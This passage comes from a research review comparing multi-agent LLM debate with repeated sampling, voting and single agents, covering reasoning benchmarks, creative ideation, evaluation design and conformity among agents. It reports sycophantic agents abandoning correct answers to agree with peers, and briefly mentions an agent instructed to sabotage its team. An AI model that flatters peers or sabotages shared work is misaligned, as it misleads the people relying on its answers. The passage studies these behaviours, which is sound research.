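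The Qwen results on GSM-Hard also show that plain repeated sampling is not always the best alternative to discussion. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over those ten answers could have scored higher. Isolated revision reached 61.0%, probably because the first prompt limited agents to four lines and the later rounds gave them more room to calculate.

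A single agent with a larger output limit sometimes did as well as several agents. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with a larger limit and an instruction to check its work scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, which equalled the self-correcting team and beat the debate. On GSM-Hard, the same approach scored only 43.5%, well below debate's 58.8%, so it is not a general substitute for debate.

Some of the margins between self-correction and debate depend on the settings. With more randomness in Qwen's word choices, its self-correction score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%. Self-correction thus lost its apparent lead, although the difference between the two methods was not significant. In a small test with mixed teams, Llama and Ministral agents reached 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating and only 50.0% by self-correction, but the same pairing did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard.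 A brief trial with a reasoning model also gave mixed results.

### Results in favour of discussion

Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a conclusion more favourable to multi-agent methods. They compared 34 configurations on two reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH, to find the highest accuracy at each level of compute. At an equal budget, debate beat sampling and voting by 1.3 points. Mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several independent answers into a new one, beat sampling and voting by 2.7 points. As compute increased, the multi-agent methods kept improving after voting had stopped, particularly on more complicated tasks.

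This makes sense if the first few samples capture most of the benefit of voting. Once one answer has a stable majority, another sample rarely changes the result, and the remaining tokens may be better used to compare the answers already collected. Mixture-of-agents was most efficient when it generated more answers in parallel than it ran rounds of combination, which also suggests that a small amount of interaction provides much of the benefit. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) accordingly describes the ranking as dependent on the budget.

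Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The estimated effect of debate was −1.5 points, with a margin of error from −6.5 to +3.5, so a gain of 1.3 points remains possible. The two studies' results differ on mixture-of-agents, which scored 7.2 points below voting in this one. This may be because an 8-billion-parameter model is not good enough at judging and combining other answers.

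Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent method had beaten one model asked once. Against repeated sampling, 70 of these wins held, but 53 became ties or losses, so many of the reported successes clearly depended on a weak baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent methods scored 4.2 points lower on average. That average may not hold for multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

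Another reply is that researchers have mostly tested bad forms of debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines what the rules of debate encourage agents to do. In competitive debate, agents defend opposite answers before a judge, so one has to argue for a falsehood. In the worst case, the judge learns nothing from their messages about which answer is right. In consensus-seeking debate, agents may abandon an informative disagreement to reach agreement.

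Their alternative is collaborative debate. Each agent supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes the other's correct points, looks for flaws in its own claims and states its confidence. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly and skips the debate if the agents' first answers agree. In the main test, agents decided whether another model's response contained a mistake. This task is promising for discussion because different models miss different mistakes. A judge that always sided with the correct agent in a pair would have removed 18% to 77% of the more accurate agent's errors.

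The main score was F2, which gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.5 out of 100 with collaborative debate, 82.1 with consensus-seeking debate and 62.1 with competitive debate. GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Collaborative debate also beat repeated sampling from either model at about 14,700 tokens, by which point repeated sampling had stopped improving. GPT-4o mini and the much weaker Mistral Small together scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o mini alone.

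These gains may overstate the benefit of discussion. If half the responses contained mistakes, even a detector that flagged every response would score 83.3 on F2. On F1, which weights missed mistakes and false alarms equally, collaborative debate scored only 1.4 points higher than GPT-4o mini in a single run (76.3 against 74.9). The collaborative agents also have a quotation check that plain sampling lacks, so part of their advantage may come from the check rather than the discussion.

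The method did not improve on repeated sampling in school mathematics, scoring 90.6% with 16 model calls against 90.8%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it solved six of 30 problems (20.0%), while repeated sampling solved four (13.3%). With fewer calls, the method had solved only three. Chen, Niu and colleagues make a stronger case that discussion helps find mistakes than that it helps solve mathematics problems.

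### When agents have something to tell one another

In most of these tests, every agent received the same question and facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents cannot contain new information about the answer. Messages can still help, just as working through a sum on paper helps without adding any facts. But the agents are only doing more computation on what each of them already has, and independent attempts also do that.

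Discussion can add more than repeated sampling when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or even two of the tosses doesn't help. The agents will do no better than chance however many times they vote on separate guesses, but they can solve the problem by sharing their results once.

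Models can fail to pool information even when the task is designed for it. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other criteria that favoured the right one, so the agents had to combine what they knew.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
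| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Agents read messages about other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote over five separate answers | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

Debate did much better than a vote over 30 answers, which used about the same number of tokens. The shared criteria made the wrong candidate the most likely choice, so more votes reinforced the mistake. But the debating agents still did worse than chance. In 94% of problems, at least one agent failed to mention a criterion that only it had received. If the evidence fits into one prompt, giving it all to one agent is far more reliable than dividing it among several and relying on them to share it.

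Dividing work among agents makes more sense when the parts are too large for one agent or can be done separately. For example, three agents could each search a different archive and report what they find. When each step depends on the one before, as in tracking down a software fault, dividing the work makes less sense because every agent needs to know what the others have just tried. Kim and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with centrally coordinated teams on software repair and command-line tasks, with the same limit on the number of steps. In the 18 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted, the teams scored higher than the single agents in five and averaged 4.2 points lower overall. These results fit the distinction, but the comparisons did not include tasks that divide cleanly, so they don't show whether teams do better on those.

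An outside check can also make discussion worthwhile. If agents propose changes to a program and a test rejects the ones that fail, right and wrong proposals no longer have equal influence, which breaks the symmetry the martingale depends on. In a small experiment on 80 programming problems with divided evidence, debate with such a check scored 8.7 points higher than a version with irrelevant messages. The uncertainty range was −1.3 to +18.8 points, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

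Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, propose to keep discussion for the questions that need it. One agent, the leader, answers alone. If the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest doubt, it consults one peer at a time and stops once it is confident. Only the leader revises, so the agents do not all drift together. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, this raises accuracy by at least

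P(unsure) × ρ × δ

where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has a good answer when the leader is unsure, and δ is how much such an answer raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, peers have a good answer half the time and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 points. Seventy percent of questions would need no discussion at all. The proof also assumes that a leader who hears only bad advice does no worse, on average, than if it had kept its own answer. An agent that gives in easily to a wrong peer would break that assumption, and the guaranteed gain would go with it.

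## Do the creative gains come from discussion or from the comparison chosen?

On questions with a known answer, much of debate's apparent advantage came from comparing its many attempts with a single attempt. The creative results need to be checked for the same problem, because a team of agents also writes several ideas and discards most of them.

### One agent or a team that does not discuss

Iterative refinement gave GPT-4.1 a mean creativity score of 0.308, which is 45% above teams with no discussion (0.212) but only about 22% above a single agent (0.253). When the baseline changes from those teams to the single agent, instructed discussion's advantage falls from 31% to 9%, and open discussion (0.224) goes from slightly ahead to 11% behind.

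The team averages cover only teams of three with different personas (120 ideas for iterative refinement and 60 for no discussion). The single agent wrote 30 ideas, five per task.

Hu and colleagues also tested the single agent against their "best-performing multi-agent configuration", which scored 0.298. They do not specify which ideas this average covers. The effect size they report (0.52 standard deviations) and the p-value (0.006) fit a group of about 360 ideas, so the average probably covers all 12 iterative conditions, including teams of six and teams without personas. The gain over one agent is 0.045, or 18%. Based on the same figures, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Choosing the best set-up after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate its lead a little.

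Someone deciding whether to build a multi-agent system needs to know how it compares with a single agent. The no-discussion teams are also an oddly weak baseline. A team that writes several ideas and votes on them should beat an agent that writes one, but GPT-4.1's no-discussion teams did worse than a single agent.

Chance may explain part of this, since the gap of 0.041 is only about twice its standard error. Separate drafting may explain some more. The agents drafted separately for half of the 60 ideas, which lowered scores by 0.033 across all the models. If GPT-4.1 lost the same amount, teams whose agents could see one another's drafts would have averaged about 0.228, still below the single agent, and iterative refinement's lead over them would be 35%. The agents may also have voted for safe ideas, since the winning ideas were high in usefulness (0.674) and low in novelty (0.313).

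### How much a good selector could achieve

Picking the best of many independent ideas is the obvious rival to discussion. According to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas written by language models, the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary. In practice it also depends on whether anyone can recognise the best one. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the chosen idea is

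μ + ρ × σ × mₙ

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten draws). The selector's accuracy is ρ, the correlation between its ratings and those of the human judges.

Suppose one GPT-4.1 agent writes ten independent ideas whose scores have the single-agent average of 0.253 and a standard deviation of 0.08, a typical spread for model ideas within one task in Hu and colleagues' data.

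| Selector's correlation with human judges | Expected score of the chosen idea |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.253 |
| 0.16 | 0.273 |
| 0.45 | 0.308 |
| 1 (perfect choice) | 0.376 |

A moderately good selector could therefore match iterative refinement without discussion, while a poor one would gain very little. The value of 0.16 is realistic for some tasks. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.159 between human reviewers' and a model judge's scores for creative writing.

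Better selectors are possible when there are earlier results to learn from. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how well thousands of model-written proposals worked on 12 scientific tasks by running their code. They then trained a model on 40,733 proposals and their results and used it to screen 5,783 new ones. Discarding half of the new proposals this way kept 82% of the top 5% by performance, compared with about 50% for a random cut. Models that judged the proposals from a prompt alone did much worse, and showing them four similar proposals with results did not significantly help. There is no such record of results for the "sorry" pandemic.

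A poor selector cannot fully explain why the no-discussion teams performed badly, though, because iterative refinement relied on ratings from the same model and produced GPT-4.1's best ideas.

### Other differences between the procedures

Open discussion may have done badly partly because its teams never started from rated drafts. Drafting beforehand had almost no effect on creativity (0.001), but that estimate comes from instructed discussion and iterative refinement. Both methods already give agents a current idea to improve or replace, so starting from drafts may add little. Open discussion doesn't, so a ranked list of drafts might help it more. The estimate also averages four model set-ups, which could hide a benefit for GPT-4.1 alone.

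The open teams' low novelty could also have come from the closing summary rather than the conversation. Researchers could test this by having agents vote on individual suggestions from the recorded discussions, then asking human judges to rate the winners alongside the summaries. Until someone does this, the open teams' poor result is only weak evidence that unstructured discussion is useless.

Iterative refinement gives the agents many more ideas to choose from. A no-discussion team votes once on its first drafts, while an iterative team can consider up to 30 new candidates. Under the assumptions of the ten-idea example, with a selector correlation of 0.45, going from six independent ideas to 30 would raise the expected score by about 0.03, even if the agents exchanged no ideas. That is nearly a third of the 0.096 gap between the two procedures.

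The result for instructed discussion is some evidence that rewriting helps too. Its agents' ideas scored 0.277 even though the agents do not rate candidates during the discussion, but that is only 0.024 above a single agent's score, or roughly one and a half standard errors.

### Tokens and the limits of statistical control

Discussion uses more computation than a single answer, and the extra computation might be what improves the ideas. Hu and colleagues' regression on token count cannot rule this out, because it covered only teams that had a discussion, with no comparison to teams without one or to a single agent. It can show that iterative refinement's lead over open discussion is not due to length.

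The number of tokens also depends partly on how the discussion went. Iterative teams with an outstanding early idea may stop soon because that idea keeps winning. The short discussions would then include many of the best ideas, and a regression might find no link between tokens and creativity even if extra turns help.

The experiments on length avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the number of turns. Allowing 60 turns instead of 30 did not improve the ideas, which is better evidence that longer conversations do not help than the regression provides. These experiments do not show what would happen if the same number of tokens were used to generate 20 or 50 independent ideas. For questions that require linking several facts, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent generally matched or beat several when budgets were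 equal.

### Comparisons at equal cost

The closest test on a creative task with an equal number of model calls is in *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where models proposed scientific hypotheses. In a plain run, an agent searches the literature and writes one hypothesis, which takes about seven model calls. In the panel version, two to four simulated experts chosen for that hypothesis review the agent's draft. Models in other roles turn the reviews into separate feedback on novelty and feasibility, and the agent then revises or searches again, for a total of about 21 calls. For comparison, the researchers used the same number of calls on three independent plain runs and kept the best hypothesis.

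| Method | Model calls | Mean score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One plain run | About 7 | 5.31 |
| Panel critique and revision | About 21 | 5.55 |
| Best of three plain runs | About 21 | 6.10 |

The averages cover 173 combinations of model and research field. Best-of-three clearly beat the panel for three of the four models. It was level with the panel for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, which also gained the most from the panel.

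This comparison favors independent runs, because the model critics that chose the best of the three also gave the final score. Some of the gain is luck, since picking the highest of three noisy scores tends to pick a run that was scored too high. A real user would have to choose without seeing those scores. Choosing at random would lower the best-of-three score to about 5.31, below the panel's. To match the panel, the user's method of choosing would have to capture about 31% of the 0.79-point gain. That is a modest requirement but not a trivial one, because model judges can agree only weakly with people. The panel also has a single author responding to critiques, so the result may not apply when all the agents propose ideas.

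*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) addresses another explanation for the gains, that agents do better simply because their instructions ask them to be different. Three models, including GPT-5.4, wrote sets of 150 slogans, short stories or uses for everyday objects. In the method that needed the fewest extra tokens, the model wrote each idea independently, with one added sentence asking it to stand out from other responses to the same task. This raised the average distance between ideas by 0.04 to 0.06 and automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, while using only about 1.1 times as many tokens.

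In a second method, the model named five broad directions in one planning call, then generated 30 ideas independently in each. Combined with the request to stand out, this method gave the best balance of variety, quality and token use. Other versions first generated a full set of ideas, then showed the model its own idea and one or two others and asked for something different. Their final sets were also varied, but much of the advantage disappeared once the researchers counted the tokens used to generate the first set.

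Hu and colleagues found that agents write more creative ideas when they can see one another's drafts and have to differ from them. But a model can apparently guess what its copies would write and avoid it without reading their drafts. The evidence for this comes from short, simple tasks, with quality scored by automatic measures. It also covers whole sets of ideas, so it does not show whether the best idea improved.

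Prompts can matter as much as procedures even when the number of ideas is fixed. Xu and colleagues generated 112 proposals per task with each method and compared the best ones on a score that combines rarity, measured performance and how hard the idea's success was to predict. Hiding much of the task description while the model looked for ideas raised this score from 0.462 to 0.530. Performance alone rose from 0.524 to 0.571, a gain about the size of the error margins.

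Some evidence also favours building on earlier ideas. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared independent queries with procedures in which one model repeatedly refines its earlier solutions. Refinement could produce better discoveries, although the best version depended on the task and the model. It also consistently made the candidates less varied. Because a single model did all the refining, this result supports iteration more than the use of a team.

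The effect of discussion is hard to separate from the effect of the comparison chosen. If three copies of one model without personas take turns reading a shared record and adding to it, each call is nearly the same as a call to one agent reading its own notes. So it is unsurprising that, in *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, one model playing every role achieved about 70% of the originality gain from brainwriting.

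*Ideation Arena* (2026) had human experts compare complete systems, and an agent workflow raised one open-source model's rating for research ideas by 177 points. But the agent systems generally used far more tokens than models working alone, so this gain, like the others, may come from the extra tokens rather than from discussion.

### Scores and judges

Hu and colleagues compared human and AI teams by multiplying novelty and usefulness scores, and the AI teams led by 1.50 standard deviations. When they added the scores instead, the lead was similar, at 1.37. We can learn little about discussion from this result, because both scoring methods compare people with models.

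For GPT-4.1, the apparent size of iterative refinement's lead over no discussion depends on the score used. With a simple average of novelty and usefulness, the lead is 16% instead of 45%. Both percentages are poor measures of the gain because zero on these scales only marks the lowest-rated idea for a task.

The best procedure also depends on how much a user values novelty. In a weighted average of the two ratings, teams with no discussion score highest if novelty gets less than about 24% of the weight. Progressive improvement scores highest between about 24% and 41%, and iterative refinement scores highest above that, so open discussion does not score highest at any weight.

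Hu and colleagues used human judges, but many other studies of discussion relied on models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model judge strongly favored AI-written stories over human ones even when authorship was hidden, while human judges did not. The model gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and several other qualities. A judge that scores all AI-written work the same cannot be used to measure whether discussion improved an idea.

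A judge's general preference for model prose would partly cancel out when both ideas come from models, but a preference for detail might not. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) tested three automatic scorers on unusual uses for everyday objects. All three gave machine ideas higher scores, but this reversed once the researchers controlled for elaboration. Several rounds of revision tend to add detail, so a judge that prefers detail could favour discussed ideas whether or not they are more original. Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by having every idea rewritten in about 100 words.

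Model judges also disagree with one another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that, on marketing ideas, their rankings of models correlated with human rankings at between 0.13 and 0.60, depending on the judge and the type of prompt. Mo and colleagues required their critics to justify originality scores with earlier papers, but the evidence that the critics agreed with people was still weakest for originality.

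### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same number of ideas, the same ratings and the same request for novelty. This is fairly easy with iterative refinement because, with three agents and 30 turns, it needs 30 calls to write ideas and 90 to rate them, and the other methods can use the same number of each.

| Method | What the writer sees | Calls to write | Calls to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
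| Independent ideas | Only the task | 30 | 90 |
| One agent revising | The task and its own recent ideas | 30 | 90 |
| Team discussion | The task and all the agents' recent ideas | 30 | 90 |

The same three raters, with the same instructions, would choose the final idea each time. If the independent ideas did as well as the others, the gains would come from having many candidates and a vote. If revising ideas worked better than generating them independently, but one agent did as well as a team, the benefit would come from building on earlier work. The team would have to beat the single reviser to show that having several agents helps in itself. No run should stop early, since that would change the number of ideas. The agents that read earlier ideas would still use more tokens, so a second version should let the independent method generate extra ideas until it has used as many.

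Human judges should rate the ideas without knowing their source, and the model that rewrites the ideas in a common style should not be one of the competitors. The judges should also rate one randomly chosen rejected idea from each run. If discussion improves the rejected ideas as well as the winners, the agents are writing better ideas. If it improves only the winners, the agents may just be choosing better.

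Small samples could easily mislead. One version of Mo and colleagues' panel looked promising in a pilot, but the gain disappeared in the larger test. If the creativity score has a standard deviation of about 0.085, a study would need roughly 280 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02. Comparing three methods, with two rated ideas per run, would mean rating 1,680 ideas, about a third as many as Hu and colleagues' judges rated.

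Those runs would also provide about 47 chosen ideas per method for each of six tasks. Researchers could calculate how much these ideas differ from run to run and have people check whether the more varied sets really contain different proposals.

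## Do agents correct one another or only agree?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can follow each agent's answer through a discussion and see whether reading the other agents' messages made it better or worse. They can't tell this from the final score alone, because a group that ends at 57% may have changed almost none of its answers, or it may have corrected many mistakes and introduced about as many new ones.

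### How answers change

From one round to the next, an agent can correct a wrong answer (a repair), replace a right answer with a wrong one (a spoiled answer), or keep its answer, whether right or wrong. Suppose agents give 100 answers, 60 of them right at first, and then repair 8 and spoil 11 during the discussion.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 49 | 11 | 60 |
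| Wrong at first | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The group ends with 60 + 8 − 11 = 57 right answers. It might seem that these agents gave up right answers more easily than wrong ones, but they repaired 20% of their wrong answers (8 of 40) and spoiled 18% of their right ones (11 of 60). They lost ground because they had more right answers to lose. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that agents repair, and s the share of right answers that they spoil. Accuracy rises only when

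r × (1 − a) > s × a

With the rates in the example, discussion raises accuracy when fewer than about 52% of the first answers are right. If the same agents had started at 40% accuracy on a harder test, they would have ended at about 45%. A group that starts at 90% gains only if its repair rate is more than nine times its spoiling rate.

The effect of a changed answer on a majority vote also depends on how many agents were right beforehand. If one agent in a group of three switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the majority is still right if all three were right before, but not if only two were.

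A spoiled answer may be a sign of conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different view and not because they have a better argument. But giving way to a majority can be sensible. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time. An agent that finds itself alone against the other two is right only 40% of the time:

(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.4

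That agent should usually switch. But the calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so agreement between two copies is much weaker evidence.

### Debates that lowered accuracy

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The agents answered separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers twice. The researchers compared majority votes before and after the debate, using 100 questions per task and repeating each test five times. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the groups.

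| Group | Common sense | Academic questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
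| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on common sense. The average change was −3.4 points on common sense, −3.4 on academic questions and +0.3 on school mathematics. Many of the differences are no larger than the error margins, which are mostly around two points, so the consistent drop on common sense is better evidence than any single comparison.

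A weaker agent can make a stronger one less accurate. On academic questions, a single Llama agent scored 55.6%. Two Llama agents and a Mistral agent scored 51.8% by voting and only 43.6% after debating. Giving the weaker model a vote explains the first drop, but the group lost another 8.2 points during the discussion.

This does not always happen. Two GPT agents lost at most 2.2 points when they debated with a Mistral agent, and the group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on academic questions. Three Llama agents lost accuracy on all three tasks, even though their group had no weaker model.

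Wynn and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept their right answers in the first round were more likely to give them up in the second. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The researchers take this as evidence of social influence. Another possible reason is that a question the other agents all get wrong is probably hard, so the agent with the right answer may have been unsure of it from the start.

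Telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce the number of spoiled answers, and in many cases the number went up. Simply instructing agents to care about being right is apparently not enough to prevent the problem.

### Agents that give way too easily

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents. It looks at questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. In two-agent debates on common sense, 80% to 86% of these disagreements ended without both agents choosing the right answer. With three agents, 43% to 52% ended without all three choosing it. This measure is stricter for three agents, because it counts a two-to-one split in favour of the right answer as a failure, even though a majority vote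 would select that answer.

The accuracy figures are more mixed. On common-sense questions, a Qwen agent and a Llama agent together scored 81.0%, while Qwen alone scored 85.5%. On harder academic questions, two Qwen agents and a Llama agent scored 73.0%, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. Three agents voting without any debate would have produced some of that gain.

Adding a Qwen judge to the Qwen–Llama pair raised its common-sense score to 86.5%, so a judge can prevent some of the damage. But when two Llama agents debated the harder academic questions with a Qwen judge, they scored 65.6%, slightly below Qwen alone, so the judge would have done about as well without the debate.

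Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.902 between how often agents abandoned right answers and how sycophantic their replies were. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to score sycophancy, and they instructed it to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that switched to a peer's wrong answer would therefore tend to score high on both measures.

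A more direct test varied the agents' instructions on a scale from 1 (a "troublemaker" that reasons independently) to 8 (a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement). Debates usually went worst when all the agents were peacemakers. The best settings often combined the two types, because an agent that never gives way cannot accept a correction. But for the Qwen–Llama pair on common sense, accuracy was highest when both agents were troublemakers. That setting, the best of 81, scored 82.1%, which was below Qwen alone. Changing the judge's instructions in the same way made little difference.

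### Teams that waste their best member

A team can do better than its average member but still worse than its best one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a task openly for four rounds and then take a majority vote. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and were scored on how far their ranking was from one by the US Coast Guard. One agent received the expert reasoning about every item, yet its team produced a worse ranking than that agent did alone.

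This happened even when the instructions told the team which agent was the expert. Naming the expert improved the results only modestly, so the main difficulty was using the expertise rather than identifying the expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

In the transcripts, agents tended to look for a position between the expert's view and everyone else's, which may explain this result. If the expert correctly ranks an item second and the other three rank it tenth, averaging puts it eighth. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams compromised more. Agents can easily compromise this way on a ranking, but not on a multiple-choice question, which has no midpoint between two options.

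Pappu and colleagues also tested newer models on academic benchmarks and found that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below the expert, defined separately for each question as whichever model did best on it. Suppose four agents are each right 70% of the time, independently. At least one of them would be right on 99% of questions, so a team that scored 80% would fall about 19% short of the expert despite beating every member by ten points. The benchmark gaps therefore show how much available knowledge a team leaves unused, but not that using one fixed model would be better.

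The tendency to compromise that dilutes an expert's advice also dilutes bad advice. When one agent had instructions to sabotage the team, performance fell only slightly. Designing agents to defer more readily to a confident member may therefore make the team easier to mislead.

### Evidence that agents do correct one another

The most favourable counts come from the 23 open-weight models that Ferreira and colleagues tested. Out of every 1,000 answers, agents corrected about 76 wrong ones and changed about 40 right ones to wrong. On their own, these models were right about 80% of the time. If the debating agents started at a similar level, they corrected nearly 40% of their wrong answers and lost only about 5% of their right ones, so they were far from agreeing blindly.

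Teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams that used one model. This is probably because copies of a model often share a mistake, while a different model may have the right answer. It does not necessarily mean that mixed teams judge arguments better. Mixed teams also had no advantage over voting when both methods had the same number of responses.

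Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In the test with ten mixed teams, the weakest team gained the most, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but lost some of that gain in later rounds. On common-sense questions, the teams scored 79.2% before the first exchange, 81.0% after it, and 78.6% by the fifth round. After the first exchange, each agent has seen the other answers, so later messages add less.

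Wynn and colleagues may have found more harm partly because their models were older and, in Mistral's case, much weaker, while Ferreira and colleagues included several recent reasoning models. Ferreira and colleagues also reran debates in which long transcripts had left agents no room to reply, which would make debate look better in their study. Their results also varied with model strength. Debate compared worst with voting in teams that had weak members, and did slightly better than voting in teams of three strong models (93.7% against 93.2%).

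The kind of question also matters. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell in every group that Wynn and colleagues tested, and Ferreira and colleagues found that it declined after the second round. One of the questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can defend either answer, and no calculation can show which is correct. In school mathematics, by contrast, an agent can point to the line where another made a mistake.

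### Agreement without a change of position

Agents can express a lot of agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. Each model first chose an answer on its own. On each later turn, it replied to another model, reported how much it agreed, and gave its current answer. The instructions for each turn were friendly (seek common ground), neutral, or hostile (test the other position).

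Under hostile instructions, the models reported strong agreement in 9.5% to 19.3% of their replies, depending on the committee. Under friendly instructions, the range was 70.7% to 96.3%. A separate model that judged the text of the replies mostly confirmed these labels, so tone changed what the models wrote as well as the labels they chose.

In two-member committees, models changed their chosen option on only 4% to 5% of turns. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model's option on its last turn was the same as at the start of the discussion. Some of the models that agreed probably held the same view from the start, so neither had to change.

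When one member of a pair mildly disagreed with the other, and the other replied that it strongly agreed with the criticism, the one criticized usually changed its option. It switched every time in two of the three types of committee and 55% of the time in the third. When it replied with mild disagreement instead, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

Criticism could also reduce a model's agreement with its own argument without changing its conclusion. After criticism, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier argument dropped from completely agreeing to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases. The probability of its chosen option barely changed.

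These were opinion questions, so no change of answer was right or wrong, and the experiment cannot show whether the models were stubborn, sensibly firm or too agreeable. It does show that polite phrases in a transcript are a poor measure of conformity. To find out whether agents influence one another, a researcher has to record each agent's answer before and after each message.

### Proposing the right answer and recognising it

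*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mixed results with two requirements. At least one agent has to propose the right answer, and the method for choosing the final answer has to select it even when most agents prefer another. Debate can therefore help most when only a minority of agents has the right answer. If no agent has it, it can't be selected, and if most agents already have it, a vote is enough.

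In one test, four agents based on Qwen3-4B answered 300 academic questions, first separately and then through five rounds of debate.

| First answers | Questions | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 217 | 211 |
| Vote wrong, but at least one agent right | 35 | 16 |
| No agent right | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 229 |

Debate corrected the answers to 16 of the 35 questions on which at least one agent had been right but the vote had been wrong. It also produced right answers to two questions that no agent had solved, but changed six of the vote's right answers to wrong ones. Overall, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3%. Du and colleagues observed in 2023 that agents that all start out wrong can sometimes reach the right answer together, but that happened rarely in this test.

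Zhao and colleagues then tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument or only to the number of agents behind it. They took saved discussions that began with both right and wrong answers. They kept the question and the proposed answers fixed and changed only the message an agent received. In one version, the message contained reasoning that had led to either the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers removed every mention of the answer and made the two texts equally long.

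In all four combinations of model and test, the model's odds on the right answer were on average at least seven times higher after the right reasoning than after the wrong reasoning. The number of supporters cannot explain this, because neither text named an answer. The wrong reasoning did little or no harm compared with a neutral message, so some of the harm in a real debate may come from seeing other agents' conclusions rather than from following their arguments.

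The mathematical case against debate assumes that right and wrong answers have equal influence, and this result challenges that assumption. Agents' accuracy also rose from 32.5% to 65.5% when they read three short messages supporting the right answer, but this is weaker evidence because agents that simply followed the crowd would have improved too.

Discussion also eliminated right answers as the agents converged. The figures below are percentages averaged over five tests and four ways of choosing the team.

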